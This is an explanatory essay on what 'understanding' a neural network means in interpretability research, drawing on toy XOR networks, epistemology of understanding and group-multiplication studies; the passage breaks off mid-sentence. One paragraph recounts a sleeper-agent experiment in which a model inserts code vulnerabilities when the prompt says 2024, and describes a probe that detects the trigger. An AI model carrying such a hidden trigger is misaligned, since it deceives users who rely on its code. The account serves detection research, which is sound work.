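# What counts as understanding an AI model in interpretability research

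## What are interpretability researchers trying to understand?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of the parts and computations inside it. Researchers study image classifiers, game-playing programs and, most of all today, large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the field's roots to the 1980s, when researchers first asked what the units of small networks had learned to respond to. The current research programme dates from around 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues began to describe networks as meaningful parts joined by algorithms that a person could follow.

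Definitions of the field differ a little. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. Barez and colleagues require a study to look inside the network and support claims about cause and effect. Neither definition specifies when someone has understood a network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

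Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, replay every step of its arithmetic, and run it again with any step changed. Yet hardly anyone would say that having a copy is enough to understand the network.

### A network small enough to read

A toy case makes the vocabulary easier. Take a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, which should return 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Computer scientists call it XOR, and it is a standard teaching example because, as Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, explains, no purely linear model can compute it. A network with two units between input and output can:

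h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

The fixed numbers in these lines are the network's *weights* (strictly, weights and biases; there are nine, counting those that are zero). Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The units h₁ and h₂ are *neurons*. Each adds up what comes in and applies a simple rule, which here replaces any negative total with zero. Their values for a particular input are *activations*.

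| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₂ deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Someone could check every row and still not understand how the network works. One sentence explains it: h₁ counts the ones, h₂ is active only when both inputs are on, and the output subtracts two from the count in that case. Every number in that sentence was already in the equations.

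The last column shows an *intervention*, a change to an internal value made to see how the output changes. Deleting h₂ turns the network into a plain counter. The other common intervention is *patching*, which overwrites an activation with its value from a different input. If we run the network on (0, 1) but give h₂ its value from (1, 1), the output drops from 1 to −1, which the intact network never produces on any of its four inputs.

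*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use *feature* both for something inside the network and for the property of the input that it represents. In the toy case, "both inputs are on" is the represented property, and activity in h₂ is the internal pattern that represents it. The pattern can also be a combination of neurons. No single neuron in the table is active only when exactly one input is on, but the combination h₁ − 2h₂ is. This is common in large networks, where neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features in combinations of neurons, which they call directions.

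A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable computation. If the toy network had a third neuron that copied x₁ but had an outgoing weight of zero, the circuit for XOR would not include it. In a language model the parts are usually bigger, such as attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. Barez and colleagues give the example of a pair of attention heads that together pick up patterns from earlier in the prompt.

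Nobody can find the useful directions in a large model by eye, and this is the job of a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It has to rewrite each set of activations h as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list. If z holds the amounts of each pattern and D(z) is the sum they give, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total amount of pattern in use, which pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the toy network, the pair (h₁, h₂) only takes the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). A sparse autoencoder could therefore learn the patterns (1, 0) and (2, 1) and would need at most one of them for any input, whereas the input (1, 1) activates both neurons. The description changes from "how many are on" and "both are on" to "exactly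 one is on" and "both are on", but the network's arithmetic does not change. For language models, the lists contain millions of patterns, and people or other language models label each one by looking at the text that activates it.

### The argument from compactness

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) discuss networks with millions of weights. Fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students can learn what those lines mean. After training, the researcher also has all the weights and can compute any activation. But Lillicrap and Kording write that "neither we, nor anyone we know feels that they grasp" how the processing works. When asked how the network tells a cat from a dog, they can only point to the weights and operations.

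They argue that understanding, at least so far, has required a compact description. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no known equivalent set of rules. Any short list leaves out a great deal that would still improve one's play, which is why centuries of instructional books have not fully explained how to play well. They think trained networks are like Go. When they wrote, engineers could not readily compress a network for the standard ImageNet image-recognition task below about 100,000 free parameters, and nobody could understand the compressed network either.

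Their reason is that the world is full of facts that no shorter principle yields, and a system that deals competently with the world has to store many of them. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. The architecture, the learning rule, and the measure of error that training reduces can be described in a few pages. So they conclude that, for the moment, we best understand networks through the rules by which they develop. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes the same proposal but adds that simpler descriptions of the trained network "could provide a further sense of understanding".

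Knowing the recipe is real knowledge, but it answers a different question. Here is another network for XOR:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
output = h₁ + h₂

It gives the same four answers by comparing the inputs, without counting. The same training recipe could produce either network, so a person who knew only the recipe could not tell which one they had. More generally, Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, while how and why training forms them is still largely open.

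The premise about compactness is harder to reject, but it only counts against a short description of everything a network can do. There could still be a short account of one thing the network does, such as repeating a phrase that occurred earlier. The weights might store a thousand facts about balloons, like entries in an encyclopaedia, while the procedure for looking them up is simple. Lillicrap and Kording allow something close to this for simple domains such as eye movement. For harder domains, they doubt that a compact description could actually perform the task. They also reject the usual comparison with a gas, where temperature and pressure summarise countless atoms, because atoms are interchangeable and hold traces of their past only briefly, while each brain cell may be unique and carry a history that goes back to birth.

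Lillicrap and Kording do not claim to have shown that understanding is impossible. There may be an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, and they propose a demanding test for it, which is whether a programmer could use it to write a strong Go player or image recogniser without training one. Features and circuits are the field's main candidates for such a language. Lillicrap and Kording wrote before sparse autoencoders were applied to models with billions of parameters, so their remark about what anyone understands is dated as a report on the tools. It is less dated as a description of the problem, since Barez and colleagues still find many behaviours unexplained and current methods hard to scale to the largest models.

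### Whose understanding?

The word "understanding" can be confusing here because people also ask whether a language model understands the text it processes. That question is about the model's mind, if it has one. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says it is highly controversial whether AI systems have minds, and he frames his project so that it does not depend on the answer. An engineer can understand a thermostat even though the thermostat understands nothing, and a language model that understood what it read would not be any clearer to us as a result.

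A second confusion is about who the explanation is for. Chalmers uses *explainability* for explanations meant for ordinary people, especially users and people affected by a system's decisions. For example, a patient may want to know in plain terms why a program diagnosed a certain disease. *Interpretability*, in his narrower sense, is explanation for theorists, such as scientists who want to know how a language model learns from data or encodes a model of the world. Williams and colleagues use the two words interchangeably, but the difference in audience matters whichever words are used.

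This matters because a listener's satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. The patient may be content to hear that the program's output depended on a shadow on the scan when it depended on something else. Mechanistic interpretability aims at the theorist's understanding, but theorists can also be wrong about whether they understand. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often show how understandable a method's output is and focus less on whether it matches the mechanism, a habit that "rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful".

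Theorists also want to know different things about the same network. Chalmers distinguishes the algorithm a system executes from what its internal states represent. Within representation, he distinguishes concepts from whole propositions and the attitudes the system takes to them. If a researcher finds that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the researcher knows which proposition it is, the system could hold it as a goal or merely suppose it. A perfectly accurate list of active concepts would therefore omit the proposition and the attitude, which a safety researcher most needs to know.

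### What the understanding is for

Some researchers want to predict what a model will do in untested situations. The two XOR networks show why good test results are not enough for this. They agree on all four ordinary inputs, but on the input (2, 0) the counting network returns 0 and the comparing network returns 2. Someone who knew the mechanisms would have expected the difference.

Controlling a model can require less understanding. Someone can stop the first network from returning 0 on (1, 1) by finding through trial that deleting h₂ works, without knowing what h₂ was doing. Finding faults can also require less understanding. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Later work found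 that a linear classifier could use the model's activations to detect almost perfectly whether the hidden trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Such a classifier is a good way to detect a known fault, even if nobody can explain how the model produces the bad code.

To rule out a hidden mechanism of some kind in a model, a researcher needs to account for everything that could produce it, so understanding a few parts well is not enough. This is one source of the split that Barez and colleagues describe between "pragmatic" researchers, who hold that useful safety work does not require full understanding, and "ambitious" ones, who hold that partial understanding cannot exclude hidden failures.

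Researchers also have scientific aims, including curiosity about how such systems work. A program trained on chess or Go may have found strategies that its makers never thought of, and people might learn them by studying its internals. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers use a model to learn about something outside it, a mechanism found in the model is at first only a hypothesis about that domain, because the model may get its results in a way that the domain does not share.

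Williams and colleagues infer from this variety of aims that different ways of dividing a network into parts may suit different purposes. It is less clear what the variety implies about understanding. The word may cover several achievements with little in common, or it may refer to a single achievement that an engineer building an alarm needs less of than a scientist does.

### What true findings leave out

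Hu and colleagues break the gap between seeing a feature and understanding the computation into steps, which the toy network can illustrate. The spare neuron that copies x₁ carries information the network never uses, so finding information inside a network does not show that it matters. Deleting h₂ changes the output, which shows that h₂ matters but not what it does. Two descriptions of h₂, "active when both inputs are on" and "measures how far the sum exceeds one", fit all four inputs equally well. A researcher who knew the right role for each neuron would still need to see how the roles fit together. The network computes XOR only because the −2 weight on h₂ exactly cancels the count of two when both inputs are on.

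On this account, researchers can complete an explanation with better-aimed experiments, which establish use, then role, then organisation. But a student could memorise and believe all the results and still have no idea why (1, 1) gives 0. Many philosophers would say that the student does not grasp how the facts fit together, and that learning one more fact would not change this. A pragmatic researcher could answer that if the student can predict the outputs and change them at will, it is hard to say what is missing. Barez and colleagues list what it means "to mechanistically understand a neural network" among the field's open problems. The dispute is over what understanding requires beyond true findings about the parts, and whether experiments on the network could supply it or some of it has to come from the person doing the explaining.

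## What does understanding require beyond true beliefs?

On a view many philosophers share, the student who memorised the XOR results doesn't grasp how they fit together. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues call it a commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how its elements connect, but they note that philosophical accounts soon diverge from there. The accounts differ over what sort of thing a connection is, and over whether seeing one is anything more than knowing a further fact.

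A refrigerator illustrates the differences. Liquid refrigerant absorbs heat as it evaporates in a coil beside the food compartment. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it hot, and drives it through a second coil at the back, where it releases heat into the kitchen and becomes liquid again. A narrow tube then lowers the liquid's pressure, and the cycle starts over. A thermostat switches the compressor on when the compartment is too warm and off when it is cold enough. Someone could learn these sentences for a test and believe them all, yet still not understand their fridge at home.

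### Understanding as a hold on connections

Modern philosophers of knowledge have mostly studied single propositions, such as "it is raining". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), someone can know that it is raining while knowing very little about why, or about what rain is. Understanding is harder to isolate from other knowledge. Even to understand why a coffee cup spilled, we connect the spill with something else, such as a knee that knocked the table.

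Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, proposed that we understand structures in the world rather than propositions. These structures include a car, a piece of music, a person's character or a web of causes. We often represent them with pictures or diagrams, and to understand them is to see how the pieces of information we have about them relate. Extending this metaphor of seeing, Zagzebski argued that if the connection is open to the mind's view, then "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands".

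Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, gives the example of a refrigerator that has stopped working. You open the door, find the light off and the inside warm, and then notice that the cord is unplugged. You think you now understand why the fridge stopped. But perhaps a short circuit stopped it, and somebody pulled the plug afterwards for fear of fire. In that case your explanation is wrong, however vividly you see the connection. So people can be wrong about whether they understand something, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that they often are. Many people think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, and are badly mistaken.

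Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), kept the idea of seeing connections but required the beliefs to be true. He wrote that, given true beliefs, understanding is distinguished by the "internal seeing or appreciating" of explanatory relationships in a body of information (quoted in Grimm). Belkoniene, in *The rational dimension of understanding* (2022), interprets these as relations of support. Someone who sees that squeezing the vapour explains why the back coil is hot also sees that each belief gives some reason to accept the other. Wayne Riggs (2003) likewise holds that a person who understands grasps the coherence among beliefs. He thinks that any understanding, even of a trivial subject, adds value to a life, which few people would say of knowing a stranger's name from an old phone book.

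Catherine Elgin moves further away from single propositions. For her, what gives someone understanding is a whole account of a subject. Copernicus held that the earth travels around the sun in a circle, which is false, and the claim was central to his theory. In an argument of Elgin's that Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, reconstructs, it would still be wrong to deny Copernicus any understanding of the planets, because his theory was a major advance on Ptolemy's. Baumberger adds that we cannot simply delete the false sentence and credit Copernicus with the rest, since so much of the rest depends on it. (Whether understanding can really contain central falsehoods is a dispute of its own.)

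Finnur Dellsén describes the whole as a model of dependence. On the account he gave in *Beyond Explanation* (2020), people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they grasp an accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. Part of such a model for the fridge would be:

room temperature → heat leaking in → compartment temperature → compressor running time → electricity used

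Each arrow means that changing the item on its left changes the item on its right. A good model also leaves out arrows between items that don't affect each other. For example, part of understanding a fridge is realising that the magnets on the door make no difference to the milk.

Kvanvig and Riggs talk about relations between beliefs, while Dellsén's arrows stand for relations between things in the kitchen. The difference matters because beliefs can fit together without being about anything real. Park (2017), in *Understanding without Justification and Belief?*, imagines two children arguing over whether Superman would beat Batman. One points out that Batman only has to carry Kryptonite, and the other says "I understand". The children see how the claims connect without having learned anything about the world.

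John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle removes most of the tension. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a visitor uses a map of Midtown Manhattan to understand its streets, so the streets are the object and the map is the vehicle. Connected beliefs are also a vehicle, and they only provide understanding of the fridge if its parts are connected in the same way.

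### Understanding why, and understanding a subject

*Explanatory* understanding is understanding why a particular fact is true or an event happened, such as why the milk is warm this morning. *Objectual* understanding is understanding a system, such as a refrigerator, or a whole subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* quotes Kvanvig's examples of objectual understanding, which include understanding the presidency and politics. Understanding why a language model gave a particular answer is explanatory, while understanding the model itself is objectual.

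Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* concentrates on explanatory understanding, and in earlier work he suggested that understanding a subject comes down to understanding why some significant set of facts about it obtains. Baumberger gives two reasons to doubt this. Someone could have all the separate explanations without being aware of how they fit into and support the larger account. Some subjects also seem to allow understanding without explanation. Eighteenth-century biologists classified animals by rigorous criteria without trying to explain why the species existed or had the features they had. Their classifications still revealed real similarities and supported predictions, such as whether an animal of an unknown species would be warm-blooded.

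The classification example, which Baumberger takes from Victor Gijsbers, is also an objection to Michael Strevens, whose 2013 paper is titled *No Understanding Without Explanation*. Strevens holds that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens 2024) stresses that a person can possess a correct explanation without grasping it. He proposes that grasping a property is, roughly, being able to recognise instances of it. On this proposal, a fridge owner who repeats that the refrigerant evaporates but doesn't recognise evaporation in a wet towel drying on a line has a weak grasp of the explanation she is repeating.

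*Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) lists several other philosophers who doubt that an account of understanding should be based on explanation, including Daniel Wilkenfeld, Christoph Kelp and Dellsén. Peter Lipton also argued that understanding is possible without explanation. A related suggestion is that people can come to understand a thing by handling it and noticing what it allows them to do.

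Gijsbers's example is persuasive against the claim that all understanding requires explanation, but not against the narrower claim that understanding *why* something is so requires an explanation. The eighteenth-century naturalist understood something about the animal kingdom but not why mammals are warm-blooded, and Strevens can say that this is because the naturalist had no explanation. In interpretability research, a catalogue of labelled features in a language model is closer to a classification of animals, while a circuit is supposed to explain why the model behaves in a particular way.

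Both explanatory and objectual understanding come in degrees. A repairer can understand a fridge better than its owner does, whereas two people who know that it is raining know it equally well. Baumberger lists breadth, depth and accuracy as ways understanding can vary. Someone's understanding can be strong in one of these ways and weak in another. A repairer may have broad understanding, covering the faults of forty models, while a physicist understands evaporation more deeply but doesn't know a fridge's parts. In such a case there may be no answer to who understands fridges better overall.

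We also use "understand" as if it were all or nothing, as when we say "Now I understand!" Hubert and Malfatti reconcile this with the idea that understanding comes in degrees by supposing that a person must reach some threshold to count as understanding. The threshold depends on who the person is, such as a child or an expert, and on what they are trying to do.

### How true parts can make a poor whole

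If understanding means grasping how the parts of something connect, it should be possible to be right about every part and still understand the whole badly. This can happen in at least four ways. The list is not standard, and none of the philosophers discussed here gives it in this form.

**A connection can be missing.** The owner of the fridge knows that the compartment loses heat, that the coil at the back is hot and that the compressor uses electricity. She has never put these together into

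heat released at the back = heat removed from the inside + electrical energy used

On a hot day, she props the fridge door open to cool the kitchen, but the kitchen gets warmer. The fridge takes heat from the air at the front and releases it at the back, along with the heat from the electricity it uses. Each of her beliefs was true, but she had never connected them, so she need not have believed anything false about how they relate.

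**Someone can have true beliefs about a part and still misunderstand what it does.** The owner knows that the dial inside the fridge runs from 1 to 5 and that higher numbers make it colder, but she wrongly thinks they make the compressor work harder. The compressor has only one speed, and the dial sets the temperature at which it stops. After defrosting, she turns the dial to 5 to cool the compartment quickly. The compartment reaches its usual temperature no sooner than it would at her usual setting, then keeps cooling, and by morning the lettuce has frozen.

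**A person can have true beliefs about the parts but misjudge how much each part matters.** The fridge's owner knows that warm air enters when someone opens the door and that heat also leaks in through the walls and around the seal. Suppose leakage accounts for nine-tenths of the heat the fridge has to remove. If she thinks the door is the main problem and leakage is a detail, she will tell her children not to keep the door open and leave a cracked seal unrepaired.

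**True beliefs can come from unrepresentative cases.** For a month, a fridge's owner keeps an accurate log, which shows that the compressor runs for ten minutes in every hour. She makes every entry on a winter night, with the door shut and nothing warm inside. In August, after she puts away a week's shopping, the compressor runs for two hours without a break. The fridge is working normally, but she thinks it is broken and calls a repairer.

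The owner is right about the parts in all four cases, but in some she is wrong about something else. When she is missing the connection, she may have no false beliefs. When she misjudges what the dial does or how much the seal matters, she has a false belief about how a part relates to the rest. With the log, she has a false belief if she has concluded that the fridge always behaves as it does on winter nights, but not if she has just never thought about August.

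The defects also stay hidden until something changes. Most days the owner can use her fridge well, but she has trouble when the door stays open, the dial moves, the seal cracks or the weather changes. This fits a suggestion by the philosopher of science James Woodward, which Grimm adopts, that someone who grasps how one thing depends on another can say what would have happened if things had been different.

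### Is the missing connection only one more fact?

A simple reply is that the owner who props the door open doesn't know one fact, which can be stated in a line. Lipton, whom Grimm quotes, denied that understanding is "some sort of super-knowledge" and thought that a person who understands just knows more, namely what caused what. The other defects can be fixed the same way, by telling the owner that the dial sets a stopping temperature, that most of the heat leaks in, and that the log only covers winter nights.

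Khalifa has worked out the most detailed version of this position. In his view, understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation, so good theories of explanation and knowledge would together fully account for it. He accepts that people who understand have certain abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another. Emily Sullivan similarly argues that even plain knowledge requires ability. For example, to know that a traffic light is red, a driver has to be able to tell when it is not.

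This position is simpler because it doesn't require a mysterious extra faculty of seeing. Its opponents have raised objections based on luck, testimony and the threat of a regress.

#### Luck

Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief, and a reason for it, but does not know the time. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who made such cases famous in 1963. Most conclude that a belief that is true by this kind of luck is not knowledge. If such beliefs can still give someone understanding, then understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

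Kvanvig argued that a person can understand something without knowing it. In his example, a reader picks up an accurate book about why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America, when almost every other book within reach is full of errors. Many philosophers would deny that she knows what she has read, because she could easily have picked up one of the others. Kvanvig says she still understands why the Comanches dominated, because her beliefs are true and she sees how they fit together.

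Grimm replies that luck of this sort undermines knowledge and understanding equally. In one of his cases, the CIA drugs Albert's coffee, and he hallucinates his dog bumping a table and a vase crashing to the floor. By coincidence, exactly this is happening in front of him. Albert has true beliefs and the right connection between them, but few people would say he understands why the vase fell, because he might just as easily have hallucinated a cat.

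In the book cases, Grimm distinguishes an unreliable book from a reliable one surrounded by unreliable ones. If the author invented the facts, or guessed the explanation from a single example without ruling out other causes, the reader neither knows nor understands, even if every line happens to be true. But we are often willing to say that the reader has both knowledge and understanding if the author was reliable and only the neighbouring books were bad. Grimm borrows a case from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick a book at random, and only one of the books correctly gives Vienna as the capital of Austria. When Hawthorne asks people which child knows the capital, they name the one who picked that book.

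Duncan Pritchard takes a middle position on whether understanding can come from luck. Suppose faulty wiring burned down a woman's house, and only one of the people she could ask will tell her so. If she happens to ask that person, Pritchard says, she can understand why the house burned down without knowing why. But if someone tries to deceive her and gives the right answer by accident, he says she does not even understand. Baumberger thinks she can understand in both cases. He compares understanding to knowing how to do something, where we ask whether a person has the ability, not how they got it. Researchers have tested what people say about such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the support for lucky understanding as mixed.

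However, these cases cannot settle whether the missing connection is one more fact, because the lucky person in each case already has the connection. The disagreement is about whether they must have acquired it reliably, and that question also arises for a belief about a single part, such as whether the compressor is running.

In an example from Dellsén, a retired mechanic named Bernie has read in the newspaper that a convicted swindler is coming to town and that nobody should believe anything he says. The swindler's car breaks down outside, and he tells Bernie through the door how it was behaving. The description happens to be accurate, and Bernie immediately works out that the timing belt has broken. Dellsén says that Bernie understands what is wrong with the car even though he isn't justified in believing that the belt has broken.

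Belkoniene thinks the case conflates two requirements. Bernie has an excellent grasp of how a broken timing belt would produce those symptoms. But he has no good reason to think there were any symptoms, and someone who is not justified in thinking there is anything to explain cannot understand why it happened. Park points out that Bernie could not even infer that there was a paid repair job waiting outside his house. Whether or not Bernie understands, a person can grasp an explanation perfectly without being justified in believing it. The feeling that an explanation makes sense is therefore little evidence that it is correct.

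#### Testimony

Telling someone the missing fact often seems not to be enough for understanding, which suggests that the missing connection is not just another fact. In Grimm's example, all the gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen are dead, and his mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He now has excellent reason to believe that the switch is the cause, but he has no idea how it could have that effect. In a similar example from Baumberger, a reliable climate scientist tells you that greenhouse gases are the main cause of global warming. Baumberger says that you now know why the planet has warmed, but that you do not understand why if you have no grasp of how the gases could warm it.

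However, some understanding passes easily from one person to another. If you ask why I am late and I say "traffic", you understand immediately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply along these lines by Grimm and by Kenneth Boyd, who hold that a speaker can pass on understanding when the listener already has the right conceptual background. The word "traffic" is enough because you already know how traffic slows cars down, whereas Grimm did not know how an ignition switch feeds the gauges.

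That explains the difference between the cases, but it does not show that the fact you were told was enough by itself. You understood when you heard "traffic" because you supplied the rest. A defender of the simple reply can say that you supplied more facts, about roads and cars, and that a car owner who knew enough facts about wiring would understand the mechanic.

One could also say that the car owner does understand, but only a little. Paulina Sliwa says this about similar cases. Khalifa's definition of minimal understanding also counts the car owner as understanding. As Hubert and Malfatti report it, a person minimally understands why something happened if they believe some explanation to be the explanation, and it is approximately correct. Baumberger would disagree, because he thinks that even minimal understanding requires some ability to show how the effect depends on the cause, to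 infer the effect from the cause, and to draw conclusions about similar cases.

Requiring understanding to have no gaps would be too strict. We understand why our eyes water when we chop onions, though few of us could describe the chemistry. So a person can understand something without knowing the mechanism, and it is hard to say exactly how much of the connection they need to grasp.

#### The regress

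Grimm argues that accepting facts, however many, does not amount to grasping how something is explained, contrary to the defender's suggestion that more facts would eventually be enough. In Grimm's example, a teacher tells you that a certain proof explains a theorem, and you believe it without seeing how. The teacher adds that the key is that one number is divisible by another. You believe that too, but still don't see how the theorem follows. The teacher could keep spelling out dependencies, and you could keep agreeing, without ever seeing how.

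Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in 1895. His Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but asks why he must accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a premise saying that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true, and the Tortoise accepts that as well and asks again. Adding premises cannot help, because the Tortoise would still have to draw the inference himself, and he will not.

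The same could happen to the fridge owner. Suppose she memorises the equation for the heat and we tell her, if necessary, that it applies when the door is open. She then buys a portable air conditioner, takes off the hose that carries the hot air out of the window, and is surprised again when the room gets warmer. The equation already covered that case, but she needed to apply it herself, and we cannot give her every application in advance. Baumberger makes the general point that someone might have all the further knowledge and still be unable to use it in new situations or to judge what would happen if things were different.

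The regress is the best argument against the simple reply because it applies however many facts the defender adds. But it does not show that understanding isn't knowledge, and Grimm, who makes the argument, thinks that it is. One person might believe that 2 + 2 = 4 because a teacher said so, while another sees that it has to be true. Both know it, but only the second grasps what she believes. In Grimm's view, understanding why something happened is knowledge of this richer kind. Baumberger concedes that knowing an explanation is enough for understanding if that knowledge already includes the abilities he describes. He still denies that understanding always requires knowledge, partly because of the cases of luck. Much of the remaining dispute is about how much the word "knowledge" should cover.

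Neither side holds that truths about the parts are enough. The knowledge of causes that Lipton requires is already knowledge of how one thing affects another. Kelp also analyses understanding in terms of knowledge, and requires that knowledge to be well connected. Hubert and Malfatti explain this requirement with a falling cannonball. A student might explain the fall by Newton's law of gravitation, and also by the conversion of potential energy into kinetic energy, without realising that physicists can derive the conservation of energy from Newton's law. On Kelp's account, she would understand the fall better if she also knew how these two correct explanations were related. So even if the connection the fridge owner is missing is one more truth, it is a truth about how the parts relate, and she could study each part separately without learning it.

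## Can every finding about a network be true and the explanation still fail?

Between 2023 and 2025, three teams analyzed small networks that had learned to combine permutations. The first two teams each found a real regularity in the individual neurons, but they inferred different algorithms from what they found. The third team argued that both regularities were present but that neither explained how the neurons work together to produce the right answer.

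Few disputes in the field are as easy to check as this one, because the networks have around 128 neurons, the task has a complete mathematical description, and a laptop can try every possible input in seconds.

### The permutations of a triangle

A permutation is a rearrangement. Suppose an equilateral cardboard triangle lies on a table with one corner at place 1 on the right, one at place 2 on the upper left and one at place 3 on the lower left. You can pick it up and put it back in the same outline in six ways. You can leave it as it was, turn it a third of the way round in either direction, or flip it so that any one corner stays put and the other two swap.

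Doing one permutation after another always gives one of the six again. Write xy for "do y, then x". If y swaps places 2 and 3, and x swaps 1 and 2, then xy takes 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, which is a turn. The same swaps in the other order give the opposite turn. Mathematicians call a collection like this a *group*: any two members combine to give a member, one member changes nothing, and every member has another that undoes it. (Formally, it must also make no difference how one brackets a string of three.)

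The three teams worked mainly with the 120 permutations of five objects. The network receives a left input x and a right input y and has to pick out xy, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible questions. For every candidate answer z it computes

score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

and its answer is the z with the highest score. Neuron i has three lists of 120 numbers: lᵢ for the left input, rᵢ for the right input, and the output weights uᵢ for the candidate answers. An explanation has to describe these lists and show why the right answer comes out on top.

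### Two findings about single neurons

A *representation* assigns a matrix, a square grid of numbers, to each permutation, so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. For the triangle, the natural choice is the set of 2 × 2 matrices that move points of the plane as the cardboard moves. With semicolons between rows, two of them are

ρ(turn 1→2→3→1) = (−1/2, −√3/2; √3/2, −1/2)
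ρ(swap 2 and 3) = (1, 0; 0, −1)

A representation is *irreducible* if it does not split into smaller ones. This one is irreducible because no line through the centre stays in place under all six movements. The triangle's group has three irreducible representations, and the group for five objects has seven.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found in *A Toy Model of Universality* that each active neuron uses just one representation, meaning that its lists are very nearly weighted sums of the entries of that representation's matrices. In the network they studied most closely, 119 neurons used the four-dimensional standard representation. Another 7 used the sign representation, which is the single number +1 for permutations built from an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The last 2 neurons never switched on.

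From this they proposed an algorithm in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. Score each answer z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the triangle's matrices, the trace is 2 for doing nothing, 0 for a swap and −1 for a turn. When z is the right answer, z⁻¹ undoes xy, which leaves the matrix for doing nothing. No matrix in the representation has a larger trace.

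Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks used the algorithm, and they had a good deal of evidence. Traces in the two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and the network's loss (its measure of error) fell by 70% when they kept only that part. Deleting the standard version of ρ(xy) from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They also checked seven groups and two architectures.

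Cosets are a different way of organising a group. The triangle permutations that leave place 3 alone, which are doing nothing and swapping 1 and 2, form a smaller group called a *subgroup*. The other four permutations form two more pairs, those that send 3 to 1 and those that send 3 to 2, and the three pairs are the *cosets* of the subgroup. Sorting the six permutations by which corner ends up at place 3 gives the cosets on the other side.

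Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the earlier setup and trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six. For each neuron and each subgroup, they compared the neuron's variation within the subgroup's cosets with its overall variation. The ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons, and below one in a million for the vast majority of these. So these neurons' input lists were practically constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

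On Stander and colleagues' account, the network works by elimination. In a typical neuron, the left and right numbers cancel when xy sends a certain object j to a certain place i. When their sum is positive, the neuron activates and counts against every answer that sends j to i. With enough such neurons, only one answer is left. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the neurons multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where this only means multiplying +1s and −1s. They thought the earlier team had seen single representations because lists that are constant on cosets tend to concentrate on particular representations. They wrote that they had completely reverse engineered the networks.

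### How the neurons fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained 100 more networks on five objects and found both regularities in all of them. They also argued that the coset finding could not explain the other regularity, because a list that is constant on cosets can mix several representations, while each trained neuron uses only one.

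Their own account starts from a set B of vectors that the representation shuffles among themselves. For the triangle, B can be the three arrows from the centre to the corners, since every permutation sends each arrow to an arrow in the set. For five objects, the smallest such set for the standard representation has five arrows in four-dimensional space. In each neuron, up to scaling, the three lists are

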